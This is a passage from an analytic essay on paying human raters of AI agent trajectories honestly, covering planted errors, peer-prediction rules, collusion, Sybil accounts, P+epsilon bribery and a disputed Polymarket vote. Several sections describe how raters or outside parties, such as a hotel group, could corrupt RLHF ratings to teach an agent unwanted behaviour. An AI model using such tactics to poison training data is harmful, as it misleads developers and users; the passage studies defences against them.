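These calculations assume that the contract knows which votes are correct, but it only sees what the majority said. Suppose three people vote on each step, 80% of steps are sound, and anyone who reads a step judges it wrongly 30% of the time, independently of the others. The third rater's expected payment then depends on what the other two do:

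| The other two raters | Tokens per item for reading | Tokens per item for approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| Both read | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| One reads, one approves everything | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Both approve everything | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Approving everything pays more than reading in every row, and the advantage is larger when another rater does the same. Two raters who approve everything outvote one who reads, just as the two colluding hotel raters did, even if they have never communicated.

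The audit also gets much worse. When all three people read the steps, the majority wrongly approves about 22% of the unsound ones. This rises to 51% if one person approves everything, and to 100% if two do. A developer who looked only at how often the raters agreed would think quality had improved.

### Planted errors

Huang and colleagues' main answer to this is to plant steps with known errors among the real ones. They suggest three levels of difficulty: obvious errors, such as contradictory arithmetic; subtle ones, such as a wrong sign or unit; and errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, such as a drug that is unsafe for a particular patient. Honest raters should approve fewer steps as the difficulty rises, while someone who isn't reading will approve nearly all of them at every level.

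Planting errors quickly exposes raters who approve everything. If an honest rater catches 70% of planted errors, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, while a rater who approves everything will miss all five.

Under the original payment rule, it takes more planted errors before reading the steps pays better than approving everything. Suppose an honest rater is right 70% of the time on all items, including planted ones, and 80% of the real steps are sound. A rater who approves everything is right 0.8 × (1 − x) of the time, where x is the share of all items that are planted errors. This falls to 70% when x is 12.5%, or one planted error for every seven real steps.

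Even then, the two strategies only earn the same, and reading takes effort. If the rater values the effort of reading an item at c tokens, the share of planted errors has to reach (1 + c)/8. If c is 1, a quarter of all items would have to be planted errors, and the developer would pay a third more for each useful rating.

A developer could plant fewer errors by attaching a much larger penalty to missing them. If 5% of items contain planted errors and missing one always costs 22 tokens, raters who read the items would earn about 2.73 tokens per item, and raters who approve everything would earn about 2.70. If reading an item takes effort worth one token, the penalty has to be about 50 tokens for reading to be worthwhile. Penalizing missed planted errors is a better use of a deposit than slashing everyone who disagrees with the majority, because the developer knows that the planted answer is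 wrong. Honest raters would still miss some planted errors and would need a deposit large enough to cover the penalties.

Writing good planted questions also costs money. If an expert on $50 an hour takes 15 minutes to plant an error in a hotel trajectory, each planted trajectory costs $12.50. Using one for every seven real trajectories adds about $1.79 to the cost of each real one, before paying anyone to rate the planted ones. Software could insert errors more cheaply, but raters might learn to recognise its style.

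Public records make planted questions hard to reuse. To justify a penalty, the contract eventually has to reveal that the question was planted and what the correct answer was. Raters could then share a list of these questions. The developer could delay disclosure until many people had answered, but raters would have to wait just as long to check whether a penalty was fair.

Planted questions are least useful against raters who use AI, because they can show that the work was examined but not that a person examined it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written responses can pass standard quality checks, and a chatbot may catch more planted errors than an honest person would. The developer could plant errors that chatbots usually miss, but such errors are hard for the developer to find, and each new model may catch them.

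### What the experiments tested

Huang and colleagues tested their auditing system on 200 examples of reasoning with known errors. It was 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. The researchers then simulated dishonest raters by flipping between 5% and 20% of the votes. With 20% flipped, their system was 63.4% accurate, give or take 3.8 points, and the majority vote was 61.4% accurate.

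By these figures, the system's lead shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0 as corruption increased, although the paper describes it as growing. The abstract also claims correct results with up to 30% malicious participants, a level this test did not reach. Flipped votes are also a poor imitation of lazy ones, because people who approve everything make all their mistakes on unsound steps, which are the ones an audit is supposed to find.

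In a second experiment, fifteen computer science PhD students audited the reasoning behind ten school-level maths problems, alongside language models and ordinary programs. The combined system scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Human auditing without the system scored 0.77, and language models alone scored between 0.30 and 0.50.

The researchers got the best result by splitting the reasoning according to its logical structure. When they split it randomly or by length, the score fell to 0.40, well below that of the human audit. This is evidence about how to present long work to raters, and it may apply to agents' trajectories too. But the researchers did not vary what the students stood to gain or lose in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about deposits. They also used only ten maths problems, which are unusually clear-cut compared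 with the things an agent might do on a booking site.

### The rater who noticed the box

Even if everyone rates honestly, slashing the minority punishes some raters who were right. When three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they split two to one on 63% of items. In 30% of those splits, the outvoted rater was right.

The problem is worse for errors that only careful raters tend to notice. Suppose the hotel agent ticks the membership box, and a careful rater sees it. The other two raters read quickly, and each has a 30% chance of noticing. The careful rater can report the box or ignore it:

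- Reporting it matches the majority if at least one of the others also noticed, which happens 51% of the time. The expected payment is 0.51 × 6 − 0.49 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.1 tokens.
- Ignoring it matches the majority unless both of the others noticed, so it succeeds 91% of the time. The expected payment is 0.91 × 6 − 0.09 × 8 × 0.5 = 5.1 tokens.

The careful rater gives up 4 tokens by reporting what they saw. If they learn to keep quiet, the majority flags only 9% of ticked boxes instead of 51%, and the developer trains the agent on the rest as examples of good behaviour. Without the penalty, reporting would cost only 2.4 tokens, so the deposit makes keeping quiet more attractive.

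Some designs apply the same idea to scores. *PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which validators score answers from language models running on other people's computers. A contract finds the median score and slashes the deposit of any validator whose score is too far from it. The validators produce their scores with software, so a large deviation may well indicate a fault or a lie.

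With human raters, the same rule could penalise someone for noticing a problem the others missed. If four people give the hotel agent 5 out of 5 and a fifth notices the box and gives it 2, the median is 5 and the fifth person looks unreliable. The penalty in Liu and colleagues' design is a fixed share of the validator's stake. At 5%, someone who had staked 1,000 tokens would lose 50 for that score, and someone who had staked 100 would lose 5. Raters with the largest stakes would therefore have the strongest reason to guess what everyone else will say.

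The validators in that design also share whatever the computer's owner loses through a low score. If a batch of answers earns 100 tokens, with 20 reserved for the validators, they receive 28 tokens in total for rating its quality at 0.9 and 60 for rating it at 0.5. They would all earn more by marking harshly, and the median rule wouldn't detect this if they all did it.

Careful raters can also lose out because they are slower. To reduce delays, Huang and colleagues suggest giving each item to more raters than necessary, accepting the first answers and discarding the rest. If five people started on the hotel trajectory and the contract accepted the first three answers, anyone who stopped to read the cancellation terms would probably be too late.

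A market could protect dissenters by slashing raters only for missing planted errors and sending a sample of split votes to an expert. If three raters split on 63% of items and the expert reviewed one split in ten, the expert would read about 6% of all items. At $50 an hour and ten minutes per review, this would add about 52 cents to the average cost of an item. The market would also have to pay a bonus to outvoted raters whom the expert found to be right. In the membership example, a careful rater still gives up 2.4 tokens by reporting the box. The expert would see so few of these cases that the bonus would have to be about 50 tokens to make up for that loss.

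Neither planted questions nor expert review can settle matters of opinion, such as whether an agent should accept a free upgrade without asking. For these questions, some researchers have proposed payment rules that reward agreement among raters only when it exceeds what chance would produce.

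## Can raters be paid for honesty when nobody knows the right answer?

When the right answer is unknown, a payment rule can score a rater's answers against other raters' answers. Researchers call this peer prediction. A good rule creates a truthful equilibrium, meaning that a rater earns the most by being careful and honest if the other raters are too.

Honesty isn't the only stable outcome. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France because everyone else there does. Similarly, approving everything can be stable among raters, because none of them gains by being the only one to read.

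Suppose that 80% of an agent's trajectories are good, and that raters who read one judge it correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They approve 74% of trajectories (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If a rater earns one point for matching another rater, the average payments are:

| The other rater | Points for reading and answering honestly | Points for approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers honestly | 0.82 | 0.74 |
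| Approves everything | 0.74 | 1 |

If we ignore effort, each rater does best by doing what the other does, so honesty and blanket approval are both equilibria. But two honest raters earn 0.82 points each, while two who approve everything earn 1 point each and avoid the reading. If careful raters are right only 70% of the time, as in the previous section's examples, honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

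Changing the payment rule for a single question can't fix this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers two raters and one yes-or-no question. In that case, any rule that collects only answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has another equilibrium in which raters earn more and their answers reveal nothing.

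### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, escape this result by using several tasks. In the simplest version of their rule, with two raters called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob both rate trajectory 1, and neither knows who the other is.
2. Alice also rates trajectory 2, which Bob never sees, and Bob rates trajectory 3, which Alice never sees.
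3. Alice gains a point if her answer on trajectory 1 matches Bob's.
4. She loses a point if her answer on trajectory 2 matches Bob's answer on trajectory 3.

A match in step 4 can't come from looking at the same work, so it measures how often the two would agree anyway. In the example, two honest raters agree across different trajectories 61.52% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Each therefore earns an average of

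0.82 − 0.6152 = 0.2048 points.

Two raters who approve everything earn 1 − 1 = 0. Any other rater whose answers don't depend on the trajectories, such as one who tosses a coin, also averages zero.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof assumes that careful raters do better than chance and can't tell tasks apart before examining them. Raters could earn the same if they all read carefully and then reported the opposite of what they saw, but that would be an unnatural strategy.

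The rule also helps the careful rater who noticed the membership box, while slashing would often punish that rater. Suppose 30% of other raters would also notice the box, and raters flag 10% of trajectories overall. Over a batch of work, each answer counts once towards agreement and once towards the penalty. Flagging the box earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points on average, while ignoring it earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Reporting the problem earns more points even though most raters would miss it, because they are more likely to flag this trajectory than an average one.

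Honesty is harder to reward in borderline cases. Suppose that Alice finds an agent slightly pushy but acceptable, and expects 15% of raters to flag it, compared with the usual 10%. She then earns more by flagging it against her own judgement. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds this problem in a range of payment rules. Rules that reward honesty when raters see only "good" or "bad" generally give the wrong incentives near the borderline when raters see finer shades, as they can in a long trajectory.

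Approving everything also remains an equilibrium, though it now pays nothing. A rater who reads when nobody else does earns nothing for the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters hidden among the others can break this equilibrium, because honest answers will then sometimes be compared with other honest answers. No matter how few trusted raters there are, a large enough payment per point makes reading worthwhile.

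That payment could be very large. If one comparison in 20 is with a trusted rater who is right 90% of the time, the lone honest rater averages about 0.01 points per trajectory. A point would have to pay about $195 to cover $2 worth of reading. At that rate, once everyone became honest, each rating would cost the developer $40.

### Covering the cost of reading

If raters are already honest, a point can be worth much less. A rater who wants $2 for ten minutes of reading needs a point to be worth at least $2/0.2048, or $9.77. Dasgupta and Ghosh include a multiplier for this purpose and suggest estimating the cost of effort by raising pay in a series of trials.

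The multiplier has to change as the agent improves. For honest raters who are right with probability p, when a share g of trajectories is good, the average payment is

2 × (2p − 1)² × g × (1 − g) points.

With p at 0.9, raising g from 80% to 98% cuts this from 0.2048 to about 0.025. A point must then be worth about $80 to pay for the same reading. An honest rater would still average $2 but could gain or lose $80 on a single trajectory, so successful training makes rating riskier.

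Developers also have to deal with negative payments. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment, but at $9.77 a point, someone who approved everything would collect $9.77 per trajectory without reviewing anything. It would be much cheaper to settle accounts every 100 trajectories and pay nothing if the total is negative. If the payments are roughly independent, honest raters would average about 20.5 points per batch, and someone who approved everything would average 2.5 because some batches would come out positive by chance. A point would have to be worth about $11.10, so an honest rating would cost about $2.27. Alternatively, raters could put up a stake to cover negative totals.

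Work on paying for effort has turned to preference ratings in particular. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who dislikes risk and finds each further increase in care harder than the last. The company pays a base amount, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on hidden test questions. For care to be worthwhile to someone who is indifferent to risk, the bonus must be at least

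cost of care / (chance of passing when careful − chance of passing when careless).

If reading 100 trajectories costs a rater $200 in effort and raises the chance of passing from 5% to 95%, the bonus has to be at least $222, or more if the rater dislikes risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran experiments on Prolific, where test questions with a near-certain answer, in the same format as the real ones, revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response.

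*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, based on how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it observed quality directly. With n checks per rater, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the steady scale. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore leave about 42% of the shortfall with the bonus and 25% with the steady scale. The steady scale also gives raters who would expect to earn the bonus easily a reason to take more care.

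The same team proposes measuring a rater's quality by how consistent their ratings are with each other, but a rater who always prefers the longer answer would score extremely well.

### Different rules need different assumptions

The original peer-prediction method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, scores a rater by how well their answer predicts someone else's. To calculate the payments, the designer must already know how likely each combination of answers is, which a developer testing a new agent won't know.

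Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, drops that requirement but asks each rater for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of raters want the agent to decline free upgrades, but raters typically predicted 35%. "Decline" earns log(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13, while "accept" earns log(0.60/0.65), or about −0.08. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion estimate it to be more common than other people do, so a rater's own opinion is the best bet for a surprisingly common answer.

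A minority can therefore do well by being honest, but this is guaranteed only when a very large crowd answers each question. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works with small groups, but pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues also doubt that asking for predictions is practical, because people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities".

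The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs neither predictions nor a large crowd, but it handles only two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues extend it to more than two with a rule called correlated agreement, which counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose Alice says "minor problem" on 20% of trajectories and Bob says "serious problem" on 10%. By chance, this pair of answers would occur on 2% of the trajectories they both rate. If the pair occurs on 4%, the rule treats the two answers as a match.

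The designer must know which answers go together, or estimate this from many tasks. The guarantee is also weaker, because some dishonest strategies may pay the same as honesty, although none pays more and answering without looking pays less. If "minor" and "serious" match exactly the same answers, a rater loses nothing by calling every minor problem serious, so the payments would not help a developer who needs that distinction.

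### Rules for comparing AI outputs

All the multi-task rules above treat the tasks as interchangeable, which doesn't suit the comparisons used in RLHF. If raters prefer attempt A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this pattern in *Carrot and Stick*.

Suppose Alice compares attempts A and B, Bob compares C with B, and Carol compares C with A. If Alice thinks A is better than B, she should expect C to have a better chance against B than against A. The rule therefore rewards her for choosing A if Bob prefers C to B, and penalises her if Carol prefers C to A. If she chooses B, the rule does the reverse. If the true order is random and raters judge each pair correctly 90% of the time, an honest rater earns about 0.43 points on average, while one who clicks at random averages zero.

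The developer needs at least three attempts at each task and may have to buy up to six times as many comparisons to form the necessary groups. Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on data about people's tastes in sushi and music. The data didn't fully fit their assumptions, but the rule still gave a stronger incentive for honesty than for misreporting.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), raters put several items in order. A rater gains a point for each pair that another rater ordered the same way and loses a point for each pair the other rater ordered the opposite way. Four trajectories form six pairs, so if two raters disagree on only one pair, each earns 5 − 1 = 4 points. Rewarding plain agreement works better here than in the opening example because, before anyone looks at the items, either one in a pair is equally likely to be better.

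If the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is therefore the best choice even for someone who dislikes risk or only cares about reaching a minimum score. The proof also holds when raters see much more than they report, as long as what they see is more likely to put two items in the right order than the wrong one. The scoring method doesn't stop everyone from submitting the same fixed order, so Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the items for each rater.

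Manyika and colleagues also designed their 2025 proposal for RLHF comparisons. Their model uses the assumptions developers make when fitting a reward model. In it, a rater can fail by guessing, or by reading carefully and then lying.

Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a payment rule should have: "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" and "effort competitiveness". Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility usually means that truthful answers are an equilibrium among people who don't know what the others have seen. Judging by their names, the other two concern raters who answer without information and the reward for effort. The proposed mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is meant to have all three, but they only "hope to prove" that it does. Until they do, a developer has no more reason to rely on it than on the rules that have proofs.

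Peer prediction can also be used without paying anyone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to evaluating and training language models when reliable human supervision isn't available. Success with language models would not show that the payments make human raters honest.

### What if raters agree on length?

A payment rule can detect that raters agree, but not what their agreement is based on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) base the most serious objection to peer prediction on this limit in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. For example, students marking essays can agree by judging length, formatting and grammatical errors, which they can see at a glance, instead of the argument.

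Suppose half of an agent's trajectories are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and raters approve the short trajectories and reject the long ones. The developer learns nothing about quality from these ratings. But the raters always agree on a shared trajectory and agree across different ones half the time, so under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, more than twice the 0.2048 for honest reading.

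Gao and colleagues prove that any rule that works without advance knowledge of the answer patterns has this flaw. In some situations, every rater would be better off if they all ignored quality. For example, a feature that takes no effort to observe might produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as quality does. A rule based only on the answers would have to pay the same for both, so raters could earn as much without the effort of judging quality.

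Raters still have to settle on the same feature. In the example, a single rater who switches to judging by length while everyone else is honest earns zero. But once more than 29% of the others use length, switching pays better even if reading is effortless. Raters may settle on length without discussing it, because it is easy to see even when the trajectories are shuffled, and many people may think of it independently.

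Gao and colleagues propose checking a random sample of answers against a trusted expert's judgement and paying a flat amount for the rest. Suppose the expert is always right, and raters earn points on checked trajectories by the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula, with the expert in Bob's place. Honest raters then average 0.256 points per checked trajectory, while raters who go by length average zero. If reading a trajectory takes effort worth 0.05 points, checking 20% of trajectories makes reading worthwhile regardless of what the other raters do.

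Adding peer prediction for the unchecked trajectories means the expert must check more of them, because raters who go by length still earn 0.5 points on each unchecked trajectory. At the same value per point, honesty pays better only once the expert checks about 63% of trajectories. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, for the peer-prediction rules they examined, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as many checks as the flat-pay scheme.

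Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checking as too wasteful at the scale required. The cost depends on how many raters share each check and how much money depends on its result. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking one trajectory in five, checking adds $1.67 per trajectory, or about 56 cents per rating if three people rate each one. Doubling the value of a point would halve the number of checks. Random checking looks like the better choice for a developer who can get trusted judgements. Gao and colleagues also report that a peer-grading system of this type worked well over three years in a large university class.

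### Anonymous raters with opinions and tokens

Expert checks, like planted questions, work poorly for matters of opinion, and peer prediction has a similar problem. Suppose that 60% of raters approve only of agents that accept free upgrades, 40% approve only of agents that decline them, and half of the trajectories show each behaviour. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, an honest member of the minority averages 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 points, but would average 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 by pretending to share the majority's view. The proof that the rule rewards honesty doesn't apply here because it assumes that each trajectory has a right answer.

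Bayesian truth serum suits opinions better, but paying raters for honesty can't give them opinions they don't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research showing that people often answer questions without holding a real view, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI.

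Agents' tasks also vary more than the proofs allow. If an agent usually succeeds at hotel bookings and often fails at expense claims, raters could approve all the bookings and reject all the claims without opening a file. With equal numbers of each, they would earn the same 0.5 points as raters who go by length. The developer could stop this by calculating the penalty separately for each type of task, but raters might still find differences to exploit within a type.

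Most of these rules also assume that raters care only about their payment, and that twice the payment is worth twice as much to them. Shnayder and colleagues state both assumptions. The second is less reliable when raters are paid in a token whose value changes. If a rater earns $2 in tokens, just enough to cover the effort of reading, and the token falls by 40% before they can sell it, they get only $1.20. Raters who expect such a fall have no reason to read. Setting pay in dollars and converting it to tokens when it is paid would largely solve this. Under the ordering rule from Chen and colleagues, honesty would also still pay more than lying if the token's price moved independently of the ratings, but the pay might not cover the effort.

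Raters who keep their tokens may come to care about the results. Someone holding 50,000 tokens worth $1 each would gain $500 if a batch of flattering ratings raised the price by 1%, compared with about $200 for reading 100 trajectories honestly. A hotel group that wants agents to join loyalty schemes could have an even larger interest in the outcome and might not care about the payment.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport to steer a model towards their own preferences. Under existing RLHF methods, even one such person can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the raters as a group. Training methods that remove the incentive to lie can also perform poorly. With k raters, the result can be k times worse than the best possible one. Both results describe worst cases, so they don't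 predict what a typical hotel group would achieve. However, peer prediction doesn't protect against a rater who is willing to lose the payment.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that earlier research on incentives typically assumes contracted, professional annotators. The paper's own method filters and weights feedback from unvetted users, which an open market could also do alongside any payment rule.

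Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the successful studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to coordinate on a single one. Coordinating would be much easier for raters who only choose between "approve" and "reject". *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* simulated participants with learning algorithms that adjusted their strategies by trial and error, and all of them converged on honesty under correlated agreement. None of these experiments involved judging an AI agent's trajectories.

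The hardest assumption to meet may be that raters don't know who they are paired with. Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on it to rule out collusion, but in an open market one person may control both accounts.

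## How can raters collude, and what makes it costly?

Someone who controls two accounts can make them agree, collect payment for both and never open a file. Easy money is only one reason to corrupt a ratings market, and it is probably the smallest:

| Who gains | What they want | What it could be worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who agree on easy answers | Pay without reading | About $2 of saved effort per trajectory |
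| The agent's developer | Better ratings than the agent deserves | The extra customers who choose the agent |
| A rival | Worse ratings for somebody else's agent | The customers who go elsewhere |
| Large token holders | A result that suits their other investments | As much as those investments can gain |

A deposit of a few dollars might deter the raters in the first row, but it would hardly matter to a company competing for thousands of customers.

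Developers have little reason to buy good ratings for their own training data, since they would be paying to make their agent worse. They do gain from buying ratings if the ratings are published as reputation, or if a client pays them for reaching a certain score. A rival can use false votes to drive customers away from an agent with a public rating page, or to teach an agent in training to avoid good behaviour. The hotel group that wants agents to tick the membership box could also attack the training data, by giving high ratings to attempts that tick it.

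### How often would a group control a panel?

Random assignment makes collusion harder because members of a group can't count on judging the same item. Suppose a market draws five raters at random from a large pool and follows the majority. A group with a share s of the pool controls the panel if it gets at least three seats, which has a probability of

10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵.

The same calculation for a panel of 15, where the group needs eight seats, gives the last column:

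| Group's share of the pool | Panels of 5 it controls | Panels of 15 it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger panels help whichever side has more raters, so they protect the result only while colluders are a minority. At $2 a rater, expanding a panel from 5 to 15 people also raises the cost of one judgement from $10 to $30.

A colluding group can cause wrong verdicts without holding a majority on a panel, because honest raters make mistakes too. If honest raters are wrong 30% of the time, independently, a panel of five gives the wrong verdict in 16% of cases. If 10% of the pool starts voting wrongly on purpose, this rises to 27%, even though the group holds a majority on fewer than one panel in 100.

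The auditing system in *TRUST* uses the same error rate and assumes that at most 10% of its human experts are dishonest. It requires two-thirds of the vote to approve an item, which means four votes out of five if stakes are equal. *TRUST* reports that such a panel would approve 84.7% of sound items, but its formula gives only 39%. Each vote is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

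The two-thirds rule also protects well against a developer who buys praise but poorly against a rival who buys criticism. Forcing an approval takes at least four seats on a panel, while blocking one takes only two. A group with 10% of the pool can force approval on only 0.05% of panels but can block it on 8%. With 30% of the pool, it can force approval on 3% of panels and block it on 47%.

All these figures hold only if the market assigns tasks to raters. If raters can claim tasks from a shared list, as in the *TRUST* annotation market, five colluders can watch for the same trajectory, claim it together and fill the panel every time, whether they make up 10% of the pool or 0.1%.

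Less obvious choices cause the same problem. If raters can drop out without a penalty, a group can abandon the panels where it is outnumbered. If a developer can resubmit a trajectory after a bad verdict, a group with 10% of the pool has an even chance of controlling at least one of the first 81 panels, which would cost about $810 in total. Specialist work also shrinks the pool. Nine colluders among 1,000 raters are harmless, but if only 30 raters can read cancellation terms in Hungarian and all nine colluders are among them, they make up 30% of the relevant pool.

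### One person, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many independent participants. This defeats any rule that gives each account one vote, because opening an account on a blockchain costs almost nothing. In a market with 90 honest raters, an attacker needs ten accounts to hold 10% of the pool, 39 to hold 30%, and 91 to hold a majority. The panel arithmetic still applies, but to accounts instead of people.

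Markets usually respond by requiring a stake. At $100 an account, the attacker with 39 accounts has to put down $3,900, but gets it back if nobody detects the attack. Tying up that money for a month costs about $16 at 5% annual interest. The stake also excludes honest raters who can't spare $100, such as some students.

Giving votes to tokens instead of accounts removes the benefit of splitting tokens across accounts, since 10,000 tokens have the same weight in one account as in 100. But then the attacker no longer needs to hide, because the rule gives more influence to whoever has more money.

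*TRUST* counts a large stake twice, once when it draws the panel and again when it weights the votes. Suppose one person has staked 30 tokens and 70 others have staked one each. If the system draws five people one after another in proportion to stake, the large holder gets onto about 84% of panels. On those panels, the holder has 30 of the 34 tokens, or 88% of the vote, and decides the result alone. If the holder had instead split the tokens among 30 accounts with one equal vote each, under simple majority rule, they would have controlled about 16% of panels.

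### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker who owns few tokens can still pay others to vote. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that costs the attacker nothing if it succeeds. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose attempt A is better, but the hotel group wants B to win because B ticks the membership box. Raters earn $2 if they match the majority and nothing otherwise. The hotel group promises $2.10 to everyone who votes for B, payable only if A wins. Each rater then faces these payments:

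| | You vote for A | You vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters vote for A | $2 | $2.10, from the hotel group |
| Most raters vote for B | $0 | $2 |

Voting for B pays more in both rows, so a rater has reason to join the attack whether they expect it to succeed or fail. (If the other raters are evenly split, either vote earns $2.) If all the raters follow this incentive, B wins unanimously, the market pays each of them the usual $2, and the hotel group owes nothing.

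Raters have to believe the promise, so the hotel group can lock the money in a smart contract that reads the public result and pays automatically. The group needs little money because it pays only if B loses. On a panel of five, it owes at most two people, or $4.20 in total.

One defense is to require larger deposits. If minority voters also lose a $100 stake, the bribe has to cover that loss and rises to $102.10. On a panel of 101, the attacker might then have to pay 50 people, or $5,105 in all. The Ethereum Foundation (2015) describes a refinement by Paul Sztorc in which minority voters lose more and majority voters gain more as disagreement increases. A rater who hears of a plan to vote for B can then earn more by voting against it, provided the plan fails. But as Buterin points out, a large enough bribe still works and costs the attacker nothing when it succeeds. Honest raters, who sometimes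 end up in the minority by mistake, also have to risk the larger deposit every time they vote.

Appeals are another possible defense against collusion. In the version Buterin considers, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the round before, so an attacker has to corrupt every later round too. He finds this fragile because if an attacker actually pays to corrupt one future round, raters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to cooperate.

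Other people may also bid against the briber. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that an attacker's gain is usually somebody else's loss, so the person who stands to lose can offer a rival bribe. Whoever is outbid has to pay up to half the voters, so starting a bidding war is dangerous. A commenter adds that if winning voters share a fixed pot and can appeal, some will try to force another round in the hope that the briber runs out of money.

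This argument applies better to bets than to ratings, because the people on the other side of a bet have as much at stake as the attacker. If the hotel group corrupts a training set, thousands of travellers each lose a few dollars on a membership months later, and none has a reason to fund a counter-bribe today.

### Can secret ballots stop bribery?

The bribe also works only if the attacker can check how people voted. Commit-reveal hides votes only until the deadline, after which they are public on the chain and the attacker's contract can read them. A stronger secret ballot would prevent raters from proving how they voted. For example, raters could encrypt their votes so that only an operator can count them, and could secretly replace a vote after showing it to a briber.

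Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) study bribery of the participants who maintain a blockchain, and separate bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. A secret ballot prevents bribes for following instructions, because nobody can prove that they obeyed, but bribes for success need only a public result. For example, a hotel group could promise every panel member $20 if B wins, regardless of how each one voted.

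That offer gives each rater less incentive to collude on a larger panel. If every other rater is equally likely to vote either way, a rater has a 37.5% chance of casting the deciding vote on a panel of five, but only about an 8% chance on a panel of 101. On the larger panel, a rater can therefore usually expect the same bribe whether or not they help.

Votes are hard to keep secret when raters are paid for agreeing with each other. If the contract sends $2 to everyone in the majority, the payments reveal how each person voted. Settling 100 ratings at once would hide most of this information, but raters would wait longer for their money. Outsiders would also lose the public record of who judged what.

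### The Ukraine minerals vote

Polymarket, a prediction market, has the most closely studied record of token-weighted voting. When someone disputes the proposed result of a bet, holders of a token called UMA vote on the result, with votes weighted by how many tokens each holder has staked.

A Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025 had about $7 million in trading. Proposing a result required a $750 bond. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. Someone had proposed "yes" too early and someone else had challenged it, but the token holders confirmed it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket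 acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but did not give refunds.

ForkLog relayed an accusation that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that the account it blames held about 1.3 million tokens, and finds that nobody seems to have made a large profit. The result was clearly wrong, but it is less clear that one person secured it by buying tokens.

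Even 25% of the votes would not have been enough alone. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) indicates that a result needs about 65%, so a holder with 25% would have needed another 40 percentage points, or just over half of everyone else's votes. The paper suggests that the holder might win them because voters earn more by matching the majority, and so may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed something else. It also found that the five largest accounts held 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%.

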